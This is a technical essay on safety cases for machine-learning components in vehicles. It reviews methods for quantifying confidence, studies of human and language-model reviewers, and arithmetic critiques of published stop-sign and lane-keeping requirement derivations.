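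A simpler approach is to report how many doubts the team has eliminated, such as three out of four. But this score depends on how the team divides its doubts. Suppose the remaining doubt is that bright light might blind the camera. If the team splits it into separate doubts about low sun, headlights and reflections, the score drops to three out of six, although nobody has learned anything new about the camera.

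Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve proposals: five that used Bayesian networks, six that used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, and one that used a weighted average. They tried to reproduce each proposal's published example and then looked for a case, usually a variation on that example, in which the result was implausible. They found such a case for nine proposals. They list an empirical assessment for only two. The evidence for most of the proposals was an example with a plausible answer, which is weak evidence because the inventor of a method can choose the example.

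Rushby (2017) slightly overstates the result by saying it shows that all the methods can fail. The counterexamples also don't show that the methods are worse than unaided experts, who make implausible judgements too. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method could still beat the alternatives on average, but say its supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to show this. Until such evidence exists, they advise against using these methods to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

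Defenders of calculation have replied with a method that follows the structure of the argument more closely. Among other tools, it uses Fréchet bounds, which do not require independence. If a goal needs two sub-claims, and our confidence in them is $a$ and $b$, then

$$\max(0,\, a + b - 1) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{both are true}) \;\le\; \min(a, b).$$

If the specification is certainly wrong, the upper limit is zero, however good the proof is. The method's developers report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect it, and they recommend it as an additional tool for evaluating arguments. This answers the objection about absurd results but does not meet the demand for evidence that the numbers are predictive. The bounds can also be too wide to be useful. With ten sub-claims at 95% each, the probability that all are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

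*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports a more modest benefit. It tries to quantify confidence in an argument that an advanced AI model's abilities can't be misused for cyberattacks. It finds that the numbers are hard to produce, but that working them out can improve the safety case. It also uses language models instead of an expert panel to estimate the probabilities of the argument's lowest-level claims. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could repeatedly make the same mistake.

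### What human reviewers find

The best direct evidence about review comes from a small study in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues. Two of them independently read three real safety cases and found faulty reasoning in every one, which suggests that review is worthwhile. But the two reviewers often found different faults.

The first case concerned a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. In nine pages of GSN, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other found 18. Only four of the 29 distinct fallacies appeared on both lists. The lists differed partly because one reviewer stopped recording a faulty inference after its first few appearances, while the other recorded it every time. However, the reviewers also found 13 fallacies outside the category that included this inference, and none of those appeared on both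 lists.

One of the faults was that evidence about one property was used to support a claim about another. For example, the claim that the design of the flight crews' training was valid had four supporting claims, but three of them were only that various aspects of the training had been specified.

Another case based its claim that the whole European airspace was safe on separate arguments for each geographic area. Both reviewers noticed that this left out interactions between areas, such as one controller handing an aircraft over to another. The requirements for individual areas were therefore insufficient for the airspace as a whole. The reviewers agreed more readily about this omission than about ambiguous language, perhaps because the missing step was easy to name.

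The third case, for a radioactive waste store in Switzerland, was much stronger. One reviewer found no fallacies and the other found three, though the reviewers later agreed that one of those three was sound. The argument was meant to cover at least ten million years, yet it assumed that people who might disturb the waste would have only present-day or moderately improved technology. Greenwell and colleagues could not see how to avoid that assumption. Reviewers can identify such an assumption even when they cannot tell whether it is true.

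Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies, including unrepresentative samples, false precision, and results from a model that nobody has shown to match the real system. They left out errors of formal logic because a program can check purely deductive arguments, and they assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception. The list gives reviewers specific faults to look for, but the original study does not measure how many more faults they find with it. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and engineers would review arguments with and without the list.

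### Language models as reviewers

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues suggest using software to help (*Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*). Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested four language models as reviewers: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model reviewed text versions of four GSN arguments. Three were for a lane management system, a component of the Baidu Apollo driving software that predicts how other road users will move, and a pain-relief pump, and the fourth was a security case for an instant-messaging server.

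The models reviewed each argument separately for each of Kelly's four stages. The researchers used three kinds of prompt, some with step-by-step instructions and some also with a worked example, and ran every combination five times, producing 960 reviews. The models scored the arguments from 1 for perfect to 5 for totally flawed, and their average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.75. The models agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, Fleiss' kappa counts a 2 and a 3 as complete disagreement, so it can understate how similar the scores are.

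One of the researchers then rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for how informative, coherent and useful it was. The table gives the averages for prompts that contained both instructions and an example. The first three columns cover only the fourth stage, where the reviewer judges sufficiency and looks for defeaters.

| Model | Informative | Coherent | Useful | Average over all stages and measures |
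| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 | 2.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 | 2.53 |

The models' objections were well explained but only moderately useful. For example, one objection from DeepSeek-R1 was that a set of operational test logs might not support two claims about Apollo if the logs did not cover both design and operation. This is reasonable, but a reviewer could raise much the same objection to almost any evidence that two claims share.

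The models were better at finding faults of form, but they were still unreliable. In the argument for the pump, a goal about delivering too much of the drug had the same label as a goal about delivering too little. DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the first goal had no support. Gemini reported that both goals lacked support, although the second had evidence beneath it. All four models sometimes missed unsupported goals or duplicate labels, which a simple program could find every time. They also objected that documents were missing when the researchers had not given them those documents.

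Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the models' reviews. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The researchers could judge whether a comment was helpful, but they had no agreed list of the faults in each argument. They therefore could not calculate precision or recall, so the study could not show how good any model was at finding faults. An experiment that planted known errors in the arguments, such as a detection distance of 45 m where the car needs 50 m, would better show how well both models and people find them.

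### Whether the effort improves safety

A review makes a system safer only if somebody acts on the faults it finds. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all worked at York, where much of the safety case method originated, but in *Safety Cases* they argue that the evidence for the value of safety cases in general is weak. They found little serious research into whether the same money and effort would do more good elsewhere. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own work, and reports from large projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

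This does not show that safety cases fail. Accidents are rare, companies keep their documents confidential, and few would pay to develop the same system twice for comparison. Habli and colleagues also expect the benefit to depend on the system. They hypothesize that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to conventional wheel-braking software in a piloted aircraft but would reduce safety incidents involving software that autonomously taxis an uncrewed aircraft. If so, structured review would be most valuable for unfamiliar systems, which include many with learned components.

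To test this, Habli and colleagues outline a study comparing a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would examine how well engineers understood the ways software could contribute to hazards, then count software-related incidents over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would readily pay for such a study and think case studies inside working companies are more practical. A case study could show whether a review changed a requirement, but not how many accidents would have happened without the change.

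## A published derivation: detecting stop signs

Companies keep their safety documents confidential, so outsiders mostly have to study examples written for teaching. One of the most detailed is the January 2025 use case that Hawkins wrote for BSI, the British standards body, to show how developers might apply ISO/PAS 8800. It follows a camera component that detects road signs, from the safety requirements for stop signs down to the training images. A reviewer can find many of the example's gaps with arithmetic alone. These gaps are not faults in any real car, because the example shows only one pass through a process that developers would repeat many times.

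The use case has three levels of requirements. The safety requirements (SR) are allocated, and the machine learning requirements (MLR) and data requirements (DR) are derived from them.

| Label | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 m |
| SR2 | Do not report a stop sign where there is none, within a limit per frame |
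| SR3 | Place stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign |
| MLR2 | Meet MLR1 over stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |
| DR1 | Use images sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera |
| DR2 | Include only signs found on UK roads |
| DR3 | Draw each labelled box so that it contains the whole sign, even if part of it is hidden |
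| DR4 | Include equal numbers of samples of every sign in the UK traffic sign regulations |
| DR5 | Include samples of every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 |

### Missed signs and false signs

Hawkins says that to arrive at SR1, analysts would decide how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles and estimate how many it will encounter. They would then use the frame rate and the software that makes driving decisions to work out how many frames must contain a detection. The car's speed and brakes would determine the distance. Paterson and colleagues use the same example in their 2025 article and suggest a careful and competent human driver as a benchmark for the permitted misses. Neither document gives these numbers, so a reader cannot recalculate the 95% or the 80 m.

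We can still roughly check the distance. Hawkins wants the car to stop comfortably. Decelerating at a gentle 2 m/s², a car travelling at 40 mph needs 80 m to stop, even if it starts braking immediately. On a faster road it would have to brake harder or detect the sign earlier, so whether 80 m is correct depends on the speed limit, which is missing from the use case.

A more serious problem with the 95% is that SR1 counts frames rather than signs, so all the misses can fall on the same few signs, as with SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians. A component that misses 5% of signs in every frame and always detects the rest would still meet SR1. If the car passes 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles, it could drive past ten of them without detecting them once. None of the ten requirements includes a limit on missed signs, although the analysis began with one.

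Pai keeps that limit in the aircraft example, where the component may fail to confirm a no-entry sign with a probability of at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The software looks at 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. If the detector misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the probability of seven or more misses is

$$\sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{12-k} \approx 5 \times 10^{-5},$$

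which is a quarter of the allowance. Pai accepts that successive images are not independent and says that developers therefore cannot use this model to verify the component. A detector that missed 10% of signs in all 12 images would exceed the allowance by a factor of 500. But the limit on unconfirmed signs is still on Pai's list of requirements, so that detector would violate it.

SR2 is ambiguous. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". Read literally, this prohibits only a false-detection rate above 99%, so a component that reported a sign in 98% of frames without one would pass. On a more charitable reading, the component must correctly report no sign with a probability above 99% per frame. Paterson and colleagues' version supports the second reading, because it limits the probability of a false detection to less than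 1% per frame.

Even a 1% limit allows up to about 18 frames with false detections a minute at 30 frames a second. Suppose the car brakes only after three false detections in a row. If the errors were independent, it would brake wrongly about once every nine hours. If an advertising board looked like a stop sign, all 18 errors could occur within 0.6 seconds. Whether 1% is low enough therefore depends on the decision software and on how the errors cluster.

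### How mean average precision works

MLR1 replaces the three safety requirements with a single score. For each frame, the detector returns a set of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Testers, like SMIRK's team, compare each box with the ground-truth box by intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A box counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5 or 0.7 (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025, *EPSM*).

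The testers then rank all the detections by confidence and calculate precision and recall at each step down the list. Suppose the test images contain four stop signs and the detector returns four boxes.

| Box, most confident first | Correct? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | No | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

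Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Here it is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.75$, or about 0.69. The detector never found the fourth sign, so that sign adds nothing to the sum. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all object classes.

There are several versions of the score. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes one that samples the curve at 11 levels of recall, which would give 0.68 in this example. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) describes two others. Testers can fix the IoU threshold at 0.5 or average the results over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is much stricter about where the boxes are. MLR1 does not specify a version, so the same detector might pass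 or fail depending on which one testers choose.

It is also unclear which classes the mean covers. The phrase "in detecting a stop sign" suggests a single class, which would leave nothing to average. If a team took the mean over all 43 classes in the data, a detector that never found a stop sign but scored 0.95 on every other class would score 0.93 and pass.

### A good score that breaks the safety requirements

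Even with stop signs as the only class, meeting MLR1 does not guarantee that a detector meets SR1. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 92% of the frames that contain one, never finds the rest and makes no false detections. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, so its average precision is 0.92. It meets MLR1, but it misses the sign in 8% of these frames, and SR1 allows only 5%.

Raising the threshold for average precision to 0.95 would rule this detector out, because average precision is the area under the curve and cannot exceed the share of signs found. But that share includes signs the detector reported with very low confidence. A real car must ignore detections below some confidence cut-off, whereas average precision summarises performance over all possible cut-offs.

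The same difficulty affects SR2. Suppose a detector finds every stop sign with high confidence but also reports a nonexistent sign, with lower confidence, in every empty frame. All the correct boxes rank above the false ones, so the average precision is 1. If the car's confidence cut-off is low enough to let the false boxes through, the car receives a false stop sign in every empty frame.

Hawkins says the single score combines a weighted assessment of the three safety requirements, but warns that developers need to understand how it reflects each of them. He would choose the final model by plotting the candidates' mAP and selecting the best trade-off between false positives and false negatives, but one number per model doesn't show that trade-off. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting the models' performance on SR1 and SR2, which would also expose both of the detectors just described.

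Mean average precision also gives every miss the same weight, whether the sign is 80 m or 30 m away. Gamerdinger and colleagues propose a score for detecting road users and lanes that weights each missed object by how soon a collision might follow and how severe it would be. The score is meant to count the most serious miss 16 times as heavily as most others. It does not cover road signs, but developers could weight frames by distance in a similar way.

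The use case requires developers to justify the 0.90. Paterson and colleagues describe two common ways to validate such requirements: experts review them, or developers simulate a system that meets them and observe what happens. A simulation would need to include the worst detectors that MLR1 permits, such as one that never detects 8% of signs. If it used only detectors with scattered errors, 0.90 could look safe. According to the article, how to define precise metrics for such requirements is an open question.

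### What overlap reveals about distance

To justify 0.90 against SR3, Hawkins would calculate distances from the video and show that "an IOU that violates the mAP also violates the distance requirement". The safety argument needs the converse, that every box that passes MLR1 is accurate enough for SR3. Hawkins's check would establish only that boxes accurate enough for SR3 are also accurate enough for MLR1.

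A simple model relates the overlap between the detected and true boxes to the error in the inferred distance. Assume that the two boxes have the same centre and shape, and that the car infers a sign's distance from the width of the detected box, so that halving the width doubles the inferred distance. If the detected box is $s$ times as wide as the true one, with $s$ below 1, the overlap is $s^2$ and the inferred distance is the true distance divided by $s$. An overlap of 0.5 gives $s \approx 0.71$, so the car would place a sign 80 m away at 113 m, an error of about 33 m. To keep the error within 1.2 m at that distance, the overlap must be about 0.97.

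For a sign 20 pixels wide in the image, that means getting the width right to within about 0.3 pixels. The labels are unlikely to be that precise. SMIRK's data requirements allowed boxes 10% too large, which would make a sign at 80 m appear about 7 m too close. At 10 m the overlap needs to be only about 0.80, so SR3 is much easier to meet near the sign.

Sideways errors are much smaller. Shifting a box of the right size sideways by a third of its width reduces the overlap to 0.5. For a sign 0.75 m wide at a known distance, this shift is an error of 0.25 m, well within SR3. Hawkins justifies SR3 on the grounds that a car must know which road a sign applies to, for example when the sign is for traffic leaving a motorway. Sideways position may matter more for that purpose, but SR3 sets the same limit in every direction.

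The car might also obtain the distance from a map, another sensor or tracking over several frames, in which case another component has to meet part of SR3. Developers have to choose a measure that suits the next component. In the landing system studied by Zouzou and colleagues, the next stage needs the corners of the runway. A high IoU does not guarantee that the box contains them, so the team also requires the box to cover the whole runway.

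### More conditions than images

MLR2 covers four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes $4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$ combinations. Hawkins wants the data for every class to reflect these features, so with 43 classes, DR5 could require 74,304 images even at one image per combination. The original dataset has about 52,000 images, and the developers set aside a fifth of them for internal testing.

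DR5 requires only "viable" combinations, which are fewer, but the use case does not list them. Unless about 30% of the combinations are not viable, 52,000 images cannot cover the rest, even if each image shows a different combination. In the use case, the developers add synthetic images, using a simple mathematical model for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. However, the only shortage Hawkins reports is of heavy rain, which can be found by counting one feature at a time. Such counts can miss absent combinations, because a dataset could contain many dark images and many foggy ones but none that are both.

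MLR2 also does not specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 in each combination of conditions or on average. Suppose all 1,728 combinations are equally common in the test, and a detector finds every sign except when high fog coincides with 50% obscuration, which happens in 144 combinations. With no false detections, it scores 0.92 and meets MLR2 on average. It fails if MLR2 applies to each combination, but every other detector might fail too, because some combinations include high fog, darkness, 50% obscuration and severe damage together.

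DR4 conflicts with what the developers do to meet it. They merge the warning signs for particular animals into one class because they have few images of each, and they discard surplus images of speed limit signs. The merged class may be as large as the others, but each animal's sign has fewer samples than a stop sign, contrary to DR4 as written. Merging the signs does no harm if the car should respond to all these warnings in the same way.

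The images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that aren't used on UK roads. Removing them satisfies DR2 but doesn't supply the UK-only signs that DR4 also requires in equal numbers. Neither conflict necessarily affects stop signs, but a reviewer can't be sure, because the use case doesn't explain how equal numbers help the component meet SR1. Paterson and colleagues say the safety justification for such data requirements is an open question.

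The remaining two data requirements are consistent but weak. DR3 sets no upper limit on box size, so a labeller could satisfy it by drawing a box around the entire image. For DR1, Hawkins notes that the images should reflect where the camera is mounted on the car. The validation reports that the two cameras perform comparably and have the same resolution, but does not mention the mounting.

### The fog result

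According to Hawkins, fog is particularly challenging for the car's camera, and the component should be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. He reports that the selected model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. MLR2 requires 0.90 over the whole range, including "high" fog. The use case doesn't give a haze level for high fog, so we can't tell from this result whether the model meets MLR2.

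To produce the haze, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, blend every pixel $x$ with a fog colour $C$:

$$x' = (1 - \epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.5$, each pixel is halfway between its original colour and the colour of the fog. The formula applies the same haze to the whole image, but real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which only 5% of the light from a beam gets through. If the fog is uniform and reduces contrast at the same exponential rate as it reduces light, a haze of 0.5 on a sign 80 m away corresponds to a visibility of about 350 m. In thicker fog with a visibility of 100 m, the haze on that sign would be 0.91, and it would drop to 0.5 only when the car was about 23 m away. The car, braking at 2 m/s², could stop within that distance only if it was travelling at about 21 mph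 or less.

The published DeepCert experiments do not fill the gap. The team tested image classifiers, which label a picture without locating anything in it, on 32-by-32-pixel images of seven German speed-limit signs rather than stop signs. They measured accuracy, not mAP. For the signs, they ran formal verification on only two small models, with 30 images. Paterson and colleagues (2025) call the plot with the 0.5 limit an "illustrative example", so it is best treated as showing what the evidence might look like.

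The experiments do show that a model can pass a test at one level of haze and still fail at a lower level. In a second set of images, one model recognised a truck in clear air, misclassified it at a haze of about 0.07, recognised it again at 0.18 and failed again at 0.365. A search based on tests found only the later failure, whereas formal verification found the earlier one.

In another case, two models labelled an image of pure fog colour as one particular speed limit sign, so haze appeared to have almost no effect on how well they recognised that sign. A stop-sign detector that labelled fog as a stop sign would do well on foggy images of stop signs, but it would also report stop signs on an empty foggy road. The test set therefore needs foggy images without signs.

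Paterson and colleagues would accept the 0.5 limit if normal operation never involves thicker fog. Showing this would require weather records and a conversion to the haze scale. If that can't be shown, Hawkins suggests that the component's developers could ask the system's engineers to limit the fog in which the car must operate. MLR2 would then be consistent with the result, but the car would need a reliable way to tell when the fog was too thick.

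### Rewording and evidence

An editor who knows the system well could fix many of these requirements in an afternoon, but the fixes would not show that the numbers are right.

| Requirement | Possible rewording | What would still need evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SR1 | Also limit the share of stop signs that the car fails to confirm in time | How many missed signs are tolerable, and at what speeds 80 m is enough |
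| SR2 | Keep the probability of a false stop sign below 1% per frame | Whether the decision software can cope with that rate, including runs of errors |
| SR3 | Set separate limits along and across the road | How accurate each position must be |
| MLR1 | State recall, false detections and overlap at the cut-off the car will use | Whether a detector that meets these figures meets SR1 to SR3 on the road |
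| MLR2 | Define fog by visibility in metres, and say whether 0.90 applies to each combination | How the detector performs in real fog |
| DR3 | Use the smallest box that contains the whole sign | How accurately people draw the boxes |
| DR4 | Balance the classes that require different responses from the car | Whether equal numbers help the detector find stop signs |
| DR5 | List the viable combinations | Whether synthetic images resemble real ones closely enough |

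Clearer wording may also show that the requirements are too demanding. If a team replaced MLR1's unspecified overlap with 0.97, meeting MLR1 would guarantee SR3 at 80 m under the simple box-width model, but the team might find that no available detector passes. It would then have to get the distance from another source or ask the system's engineers whether the car needs to know it to within 1.2 m so far from the sign.

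## A published derivation: keeping a car in its lane

The stop-sign use case leaves out the figures that would connect its 95% and its 80 m to a tolerable number of missed signs. A second derivation from York, in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), starts from how often a car may leave its lane and ends with scores for the software that finds the lane markings. It includes enough intermediate figures for us to recalculate most of the steps, and several of the steps are invalid.

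The car has automated lane centring, which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes as continuous sideways control that keeps a vehicle in its lane. The case study is meant to fill a known gap. *The Missing Link* (2022) points out that safety cases for automated driving state requirements for the whole system, while safety cases for perception components lack an argument connecting the component to those requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins found the same gap in York's own methods, because neither AMLAS nor SACE, its counterpart for whole autonomous systems, explains in detail how to write or trace requirements for a learned component. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe their case study as the first to show this in detail. An earlier York paper, *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, had a similar aim, so the claim depends on what counts as detailed.

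### From the lane to the camera

The car is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h) along a US highway with 3.7 m lanes. It does not overtake. A learned component finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller sets the steering angle.

| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| System | Keep the car within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below $10^{-8}$ per hour |
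| Perception | Keep any run of frames in which the lateral position is wrong by over 0.66 m to at most 143 (permitted chance of failure: $4.7 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour) |
| Perception | Do not extrapolate lane markings for more than 0.94 s |
| Model | Classify with an accuracy of at least 0.889 |
| Model | Reach a recall above 0.910 |
| Model | Reach a precision above 0.995 |
| Model | Keep the average mean squared error of correctly detected lanes below 0.66 m |

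The system goal allows one failure in 100 million hours, which is far too rare to check by driving. Shahbeigi and colleagues divided this allowance using published failure rates for components of autonomous vehicles, and gave perception 47% of it. Such rates are better suited to parts that wear out than to software whose errors depend on the road ahead.

Extrapolation means that the tracker carries on from earlier detections when it has no current ones. The case study later treats 0.94 s as 94 frames, so the camera must take 100 frames a second, and 143 frames last 1.43 s. But the limit is in frames, so if another team reused the requirement with a camera that takes 30 frames a second, the car could travel almost 150 m with a large position error and still comply.

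The 0.66 m is plausible. A car in the middle of its lane has 0.95 m to spare on each side, so a lasting error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m for imperfect steering. The 143 frames are harder to defend, because the requirement does not limit how large the error may be during them. The case study assumes a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², which presumably acts sideways, since the speed is constant. If a large error made the controller steer at that limit, the car would reach the edge of its lane in about 0.8 s, well before the 143 frames (1.43 s) had passed.

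One accurate frame also restarts the count. A component could be wrong for 143 frames, right for one and wrong for another 143 without ever violating the requirement, even though its estimates would be wrong 99% of the time. A limit on the number of inaccurate frames in any two-second period would rule this out.

The requirement on extrapolation has a different problem. If the camera sees no markings for more than 29 m, perhaps because roadworks have removed them, a tracker that relies on it can neither measure the car's position nor continue to extrapolate. The requirement is then unrealisable unless the car has another way to keep its place in the lane or the operational design domain excludes such roads.

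### A template for component requirements

Shahbeigi and colleagues begin the next step with a requirement in a conventional style: when lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the tracker. No learned detector always does this, and the sentence gives no indication of how often it may fail. They therefore extend the template that NASA's FRET uses:

[{context}] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]

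The context is the part of the ODD in which the requirement applies. The metric is a measurable quantity, such as lateral displacement, and the acceptance criteria set a threshold for it. The input number is the number of frames the requirement covers. A requirement in this form might read: "In dry daylight, when lane markings are present, the lateral error SHALL be at most 0.66 m in at least one of any 144 successive frames, with a chance of violation below $6 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, always."

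The input number is the most useful addition. SMIRK's 93% and the stop-sign component's 95% both allow long runs of misses because they count frames regardless of order. An engineer who has to fill in an input number must at least consider such runs.

The confidence field is less clear. Shahbeigi and colleagues define it as when the condition must hold, such as always or at least 90% of the time, but also say that it reflects uncertainty about the requirement. The difference matters because a failure probability of $6 \times 10^{-10}$ offers little protection if the requirement may lapse 10% of the time, but may offer a lot if the requirement always applies and engineers are 90% confident in it. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the details to later work.

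The team writes four requirements for the component.

- The first applies the 0.66 m tolerance to the left and right lane boundaries.
- The second deals with false detections, and uses a minimum length of 30 cm to exclude debris and fragments of worn paint.
- The third covers missed markings.
- The fourth limits runs of frames in which the component reports nothing to fewer than 94.

Shahbeigi and colleagues explain the 30 cm as the minimum length of a standard broken lane marking, and they expect to refine the figure through testing. Broken lines on US highways normally have painted segments 10 feet (about 3 m) long, so the figure may be too small by a factor of ten.

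The fourth requirement includes frames in which the component correctly reports nothing because there are no lane markings to see. That makes sense for the tracker, which has to extrapolate both when the component misses a marking and when there is none. But training the component can't fix missing markings, so the requirement on the component also contains an assumption about the highway's markings.

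### From a long run to a single frame

Developers usually measure a model frame by frame, so the team has to convert its limits on long runs into error rates for single frames. For the fourth requirement, the resulting limit allows the component to report nothing in up to 79.8% of frames. We can reproduce this figure by assuming that frames are independent and that the allowed probability of 94 empty frames in a row is $6 \times 10^{-10}$, since $0.798^{94} \approx 6 \times 10^{-10}$. However, the frames are not independent, because the car moves only 31 cm between them and a frame without visible markings usually follows another such frame.

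Shahbeigi and colleagues allow for such clustering when they limit errors, meaning missed and false detections together. They assume that the chance of an error grows by a factor of 1.05 with every frame, and that the cumulative probability over 143 frames must stay below $6 \times 10^{-10}$. From this they conclude that the initial error rate $P$ must be below 0.027. They leave the full derivation for a longer paper, but multiplying the 143 probabilities together gives the same answer:

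$$P \times 1.05P \times 1.05^2P \times \dots \times 1.05^{142}P = P^{143} \times 1.05^{143 \times 142/2} = 6 \times 10^{-10}, \quad \text{so } P \approx 0.027.$$

If they used this calculation, they made a mistake. With $P$ at 0.027, the calculated probability of an error passes 1 at the 76th frame and exceeds 27 by the last, but a probability can't be greater than 1.

The safety target also has little effect on the limit the formula gives. If the target were a thousand times stricter, the limit would fall only from 2.7% to 2.6%. If the engineers accepted certain failure and put 1 on the right-hand side, the limit would still be 3.1%. Nearly all of the 2.7% comes from the factor of 1.05, for which the case study offers no measurements, even though the figure appears to follow from the goal of $10^{-8}$ per hour.

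Other assumptions about clustering lead to very different limits for the same target.

| Assumption about errors | Highest permitted error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Each frame is independent | 86% |
| The chance grows by 5% per frame until it reaches 1 | 24% |
| The chance grows by 5% per frame without limit | 2.7% |
| Every error lasts for the whole 143 frames | 0.00000006% |

Shahbeigi and colleagues call their growth model conservative. It is stricter than the corrected version in the second row, but it may not be conservative for a real detector. Suppose a detector is wrong in 1% of frames, its runs of consecutive wrong frames last half a second on average, and each wrong frame has the same chance of being the last in its run. The detector would have about 72 such runs an hour, and about four of them would exceed 143 frames. If each of these longer runs displaced the estimated position by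 more than 0.66 m, the car would violate the perception requirement about four times an hour, even though its detector was 99% accurate. A team would need to measure how long its detector's errors last, using continuous video from many roads.

### An allowance per window or per hour

The case study gives no unit for the $6 \times 10^{-10}$ in this calculation. The allowances above it are per hour, but the calculation covers a window of 143 frames.

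An hour contains about 2,500 windows of 1.43 s. If each window may fail with probability $6 \times 10^{-10}$ and they fail independently, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is about $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$. That is about 320 times the allowance for perception and 150 times the allowance for the whole car. The true figure could be higher, because a run of errors can start at any frame, not only at the start of a window.

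If the figure is per hour, the allowed probability of failure per window is only about $2.4 \times 10^{-13}$. The limit on errors would again change very little, from 2.7% to 2.6%, and the limit on frames without detections would fall from 79.8% to about 73%. Correcting the unit therefore makes a large difference to the claim that the scores support but little difference to the scores developers have to reach, so a reviewer who looked only at the scores would probably miss it.

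### The four model requirements

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive an error limit of 2.7%, which corresponds to an accuracy of 97.3%, but then require only 88.9%. That permits errors in 11.1% of frames, about four times the derived limit. They explain that they balanced the 97.3% against architectural mitigations and offline validation results, and they describe 88.9% as a practical lower bound. They do not name the mitigations or give the results.

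Mitigation could justify a lower figure if, for example, a map or second sensor corrected some of the component's errors before they reached the controller. To bring 11.1% down to 2.7%, the mitigation would have to remove about three-quarters of the errors, including those that persist for many frames. The safety argument would then need a requirement on the map or sensor, with its own evidence, and the case study has none.

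The accuracy requirement turns out to be redundant anyway. Let $m$ be the share of frames that contain markings. A detector that only just meets the recall and precision requirements misses 9% of the markings, and its false detections amount to about 0.46% of them. Its overall error rate is therefore

$$m\left[(1 - 0.910) + 0.910\left(\frac{1}{0.995} - 1\right)\right] \approx 0.095\,m.$$

The error rate cannot exceed 9.5%, so any detector that meets both requirements is at least 90.5% accurate. But it can exceed the derived limit of 2.7% when more than about 29% of frames contain markings. If 95% do, which seems more likely on a highway, it can reach 9%.

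Shahbeigi and colleagues say they obtained the recall and precision thresholds by exploring combinations that satisfied both limits, 2.7% for errors and 79.8% for frames without detections. But if fewer than about 22% of frames contain markings, a detector that exactly meets the thresholds will detect nothing in more than 79.8% of frames. The thresholds therefore guarantee both limits only on roads where between 22% and 29% of frames contain markings. The researchers acknowledge that an unbalanced dataset can hide a model's weaknesses, but defer the effect to their later work on confidence. A team could avoid this problem by stating the share of frames with markings as an assumption and recalculating the thresholds from it.

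The fourth model requirement has the wrong unit. Squaring an error in metres gives square metres, so the limit on mean squared error cannot be 0.66 m. If the limit is 0.66 m², it corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, which exceeds the perception requirement's limit of 0.66 m. To limit the typical error to 0.66 m, the team should have used 0.44 m².

Suppose the camera sits slightly askew, so that the component reports both lane boundaries 0.8 m too far to the left. If testers still count the markings as found, recall and precision can be perfect, and the mean squared error is 0.64 m², just inside the limit. But the estimated position is wrong by more than 0.66 m in every frame, so the perception requirement always fails even though all four model requirements are met. The car might still stay in its lane, with 15 cm to spare.

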